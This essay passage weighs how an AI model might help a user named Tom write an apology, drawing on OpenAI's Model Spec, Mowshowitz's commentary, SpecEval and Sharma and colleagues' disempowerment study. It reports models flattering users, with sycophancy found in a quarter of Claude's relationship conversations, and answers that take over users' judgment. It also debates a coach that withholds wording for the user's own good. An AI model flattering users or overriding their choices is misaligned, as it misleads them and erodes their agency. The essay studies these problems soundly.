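OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, covers several of these choices. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises it around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of human agency is about leaving users better able to make sense of a situation, reach their own decisions and carry them out. The value of care also covers the situation of anyone affected by the model's work, which here plainly includes Claire. Honesty and transparency, as summarised there, concern what the model itself knows and does, so they don't clearly settle whether Claire should learn how Tom wrote his letter.

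Under the Spec, the model should also avoid flattery by default. Tom can ask for the case in his favour, but the model shouldn't assume he wants it just because he would like to hear it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage closely relevant to apologies, about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". This would seem to let the model ask Tom about the reading, but not refuse to write until he answers.

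Mowshowitz complains that several principles already settle many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples don't help with hard cases. The angry email arguably has this fault, since almost everyone would accept a reminder to wait. It is harder to say what a model should do for someone who asks for a finished condolence letter every week and has never regretted sending one. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which he says emphasises character and virtue.

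These documents describe intentions, which models don't always meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, Newsroom America reports. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 earlier models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own specifications. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even though the judges were the developers' own models. Anthropic calls user wellbeing a core priority, yet its own classifier detected sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's relationship conversations.

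Part of the difficulty may lie in training, where developers commonly reward an assistant using a preference model, a program that learns which answers people like. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models discouraged answers that take over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each up to 32 times, and selected the answer the preference model scored highest. Answers that took over the user's judgment became neither much rarer nor much more common as the preference model had more to choose from, so it did little to encourage or discourage them.

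Raw user ratings would probably have been worse, because people tended to approve of the conversations in which they handed over the most. Sharma and colleagues also found that the moderate and severe patterns became more common in conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the people who leave ratings and what they are willing to confide may have changed over the year.

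### Who pays for the friction

The obvious objection to the interviewer and the coach is that Tom is an adult and asked for a letter. He may have good reasons for wanting one quickly, and a company has no special standing to decide that he needs practice in remorse. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power over one's life. Their example is a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. On their account, losing a skill matters if people need it to see accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Noticing what one has done to a sister surely qualifies, but phrasing the apology gracefully may not, which would favour the interviewer over the coach.

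The burden is also unequal. If Tom types four answers of 40 words each at 40 words a minute, the interview takes him four minutes. Someone who manages eight words a minute, because of a disability or an unfamiliar language, needs 20. The participants in *PeerPen* valued AI because it lightened the emotional work, and a coach puts some of that work back. For a person in acute distress, questions can be harmful. Sharma and colleagues warn that putting a user's independence first in a crisis could do harm if it delays help with their immediate safety.

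Some of this friction isn't an imposition, though. A good human ghostwriter would also ask Tom why he missed the wedding, because nobody can write a decent apology without knowing. Asking "What happened?" would have kept the false "couldn't" out of the letter, and Tom could answer by voice in 20 seconds. The objection is much stronger against a coach that withholds wording for Tom's own good.

User-chosen settings could address much of the rest. Tom might choose ghostwriting for complaints to his landlord, editing for work and an interview for family. He could choose these on a calm Sunday, and they would still apply on the night of a quarrel, when he would be more likely to take the quick letter. The Spec's structure would allow this, since users can explicitly override its user-level principles. An assistant could also let people look back afterwards, which adds no delay when they are writing.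 Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the company's page on the study by Sharma and colleagues, links to a July 2026 announcement of a way for users to reflect on how they use Claude.

People who already worry about relying on a chatbot are the most likely to turn on the interview setting, while someone who no longer notices what they delegate has no reason to look for it. The default therefore matters more than which other settings are available. For an apology, a reasonable default would be to ask one or two questions and show a "just write it" button, which Tom could press without explaining himself.

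The case for a coach is stronger for a fourteen-year-old, who has less practice to fall back on. Adults already make fourteen-year-olds do other things the slow way to learn. But fourteen-year-olds are also quite likely to find a chatbot that skips the questions.
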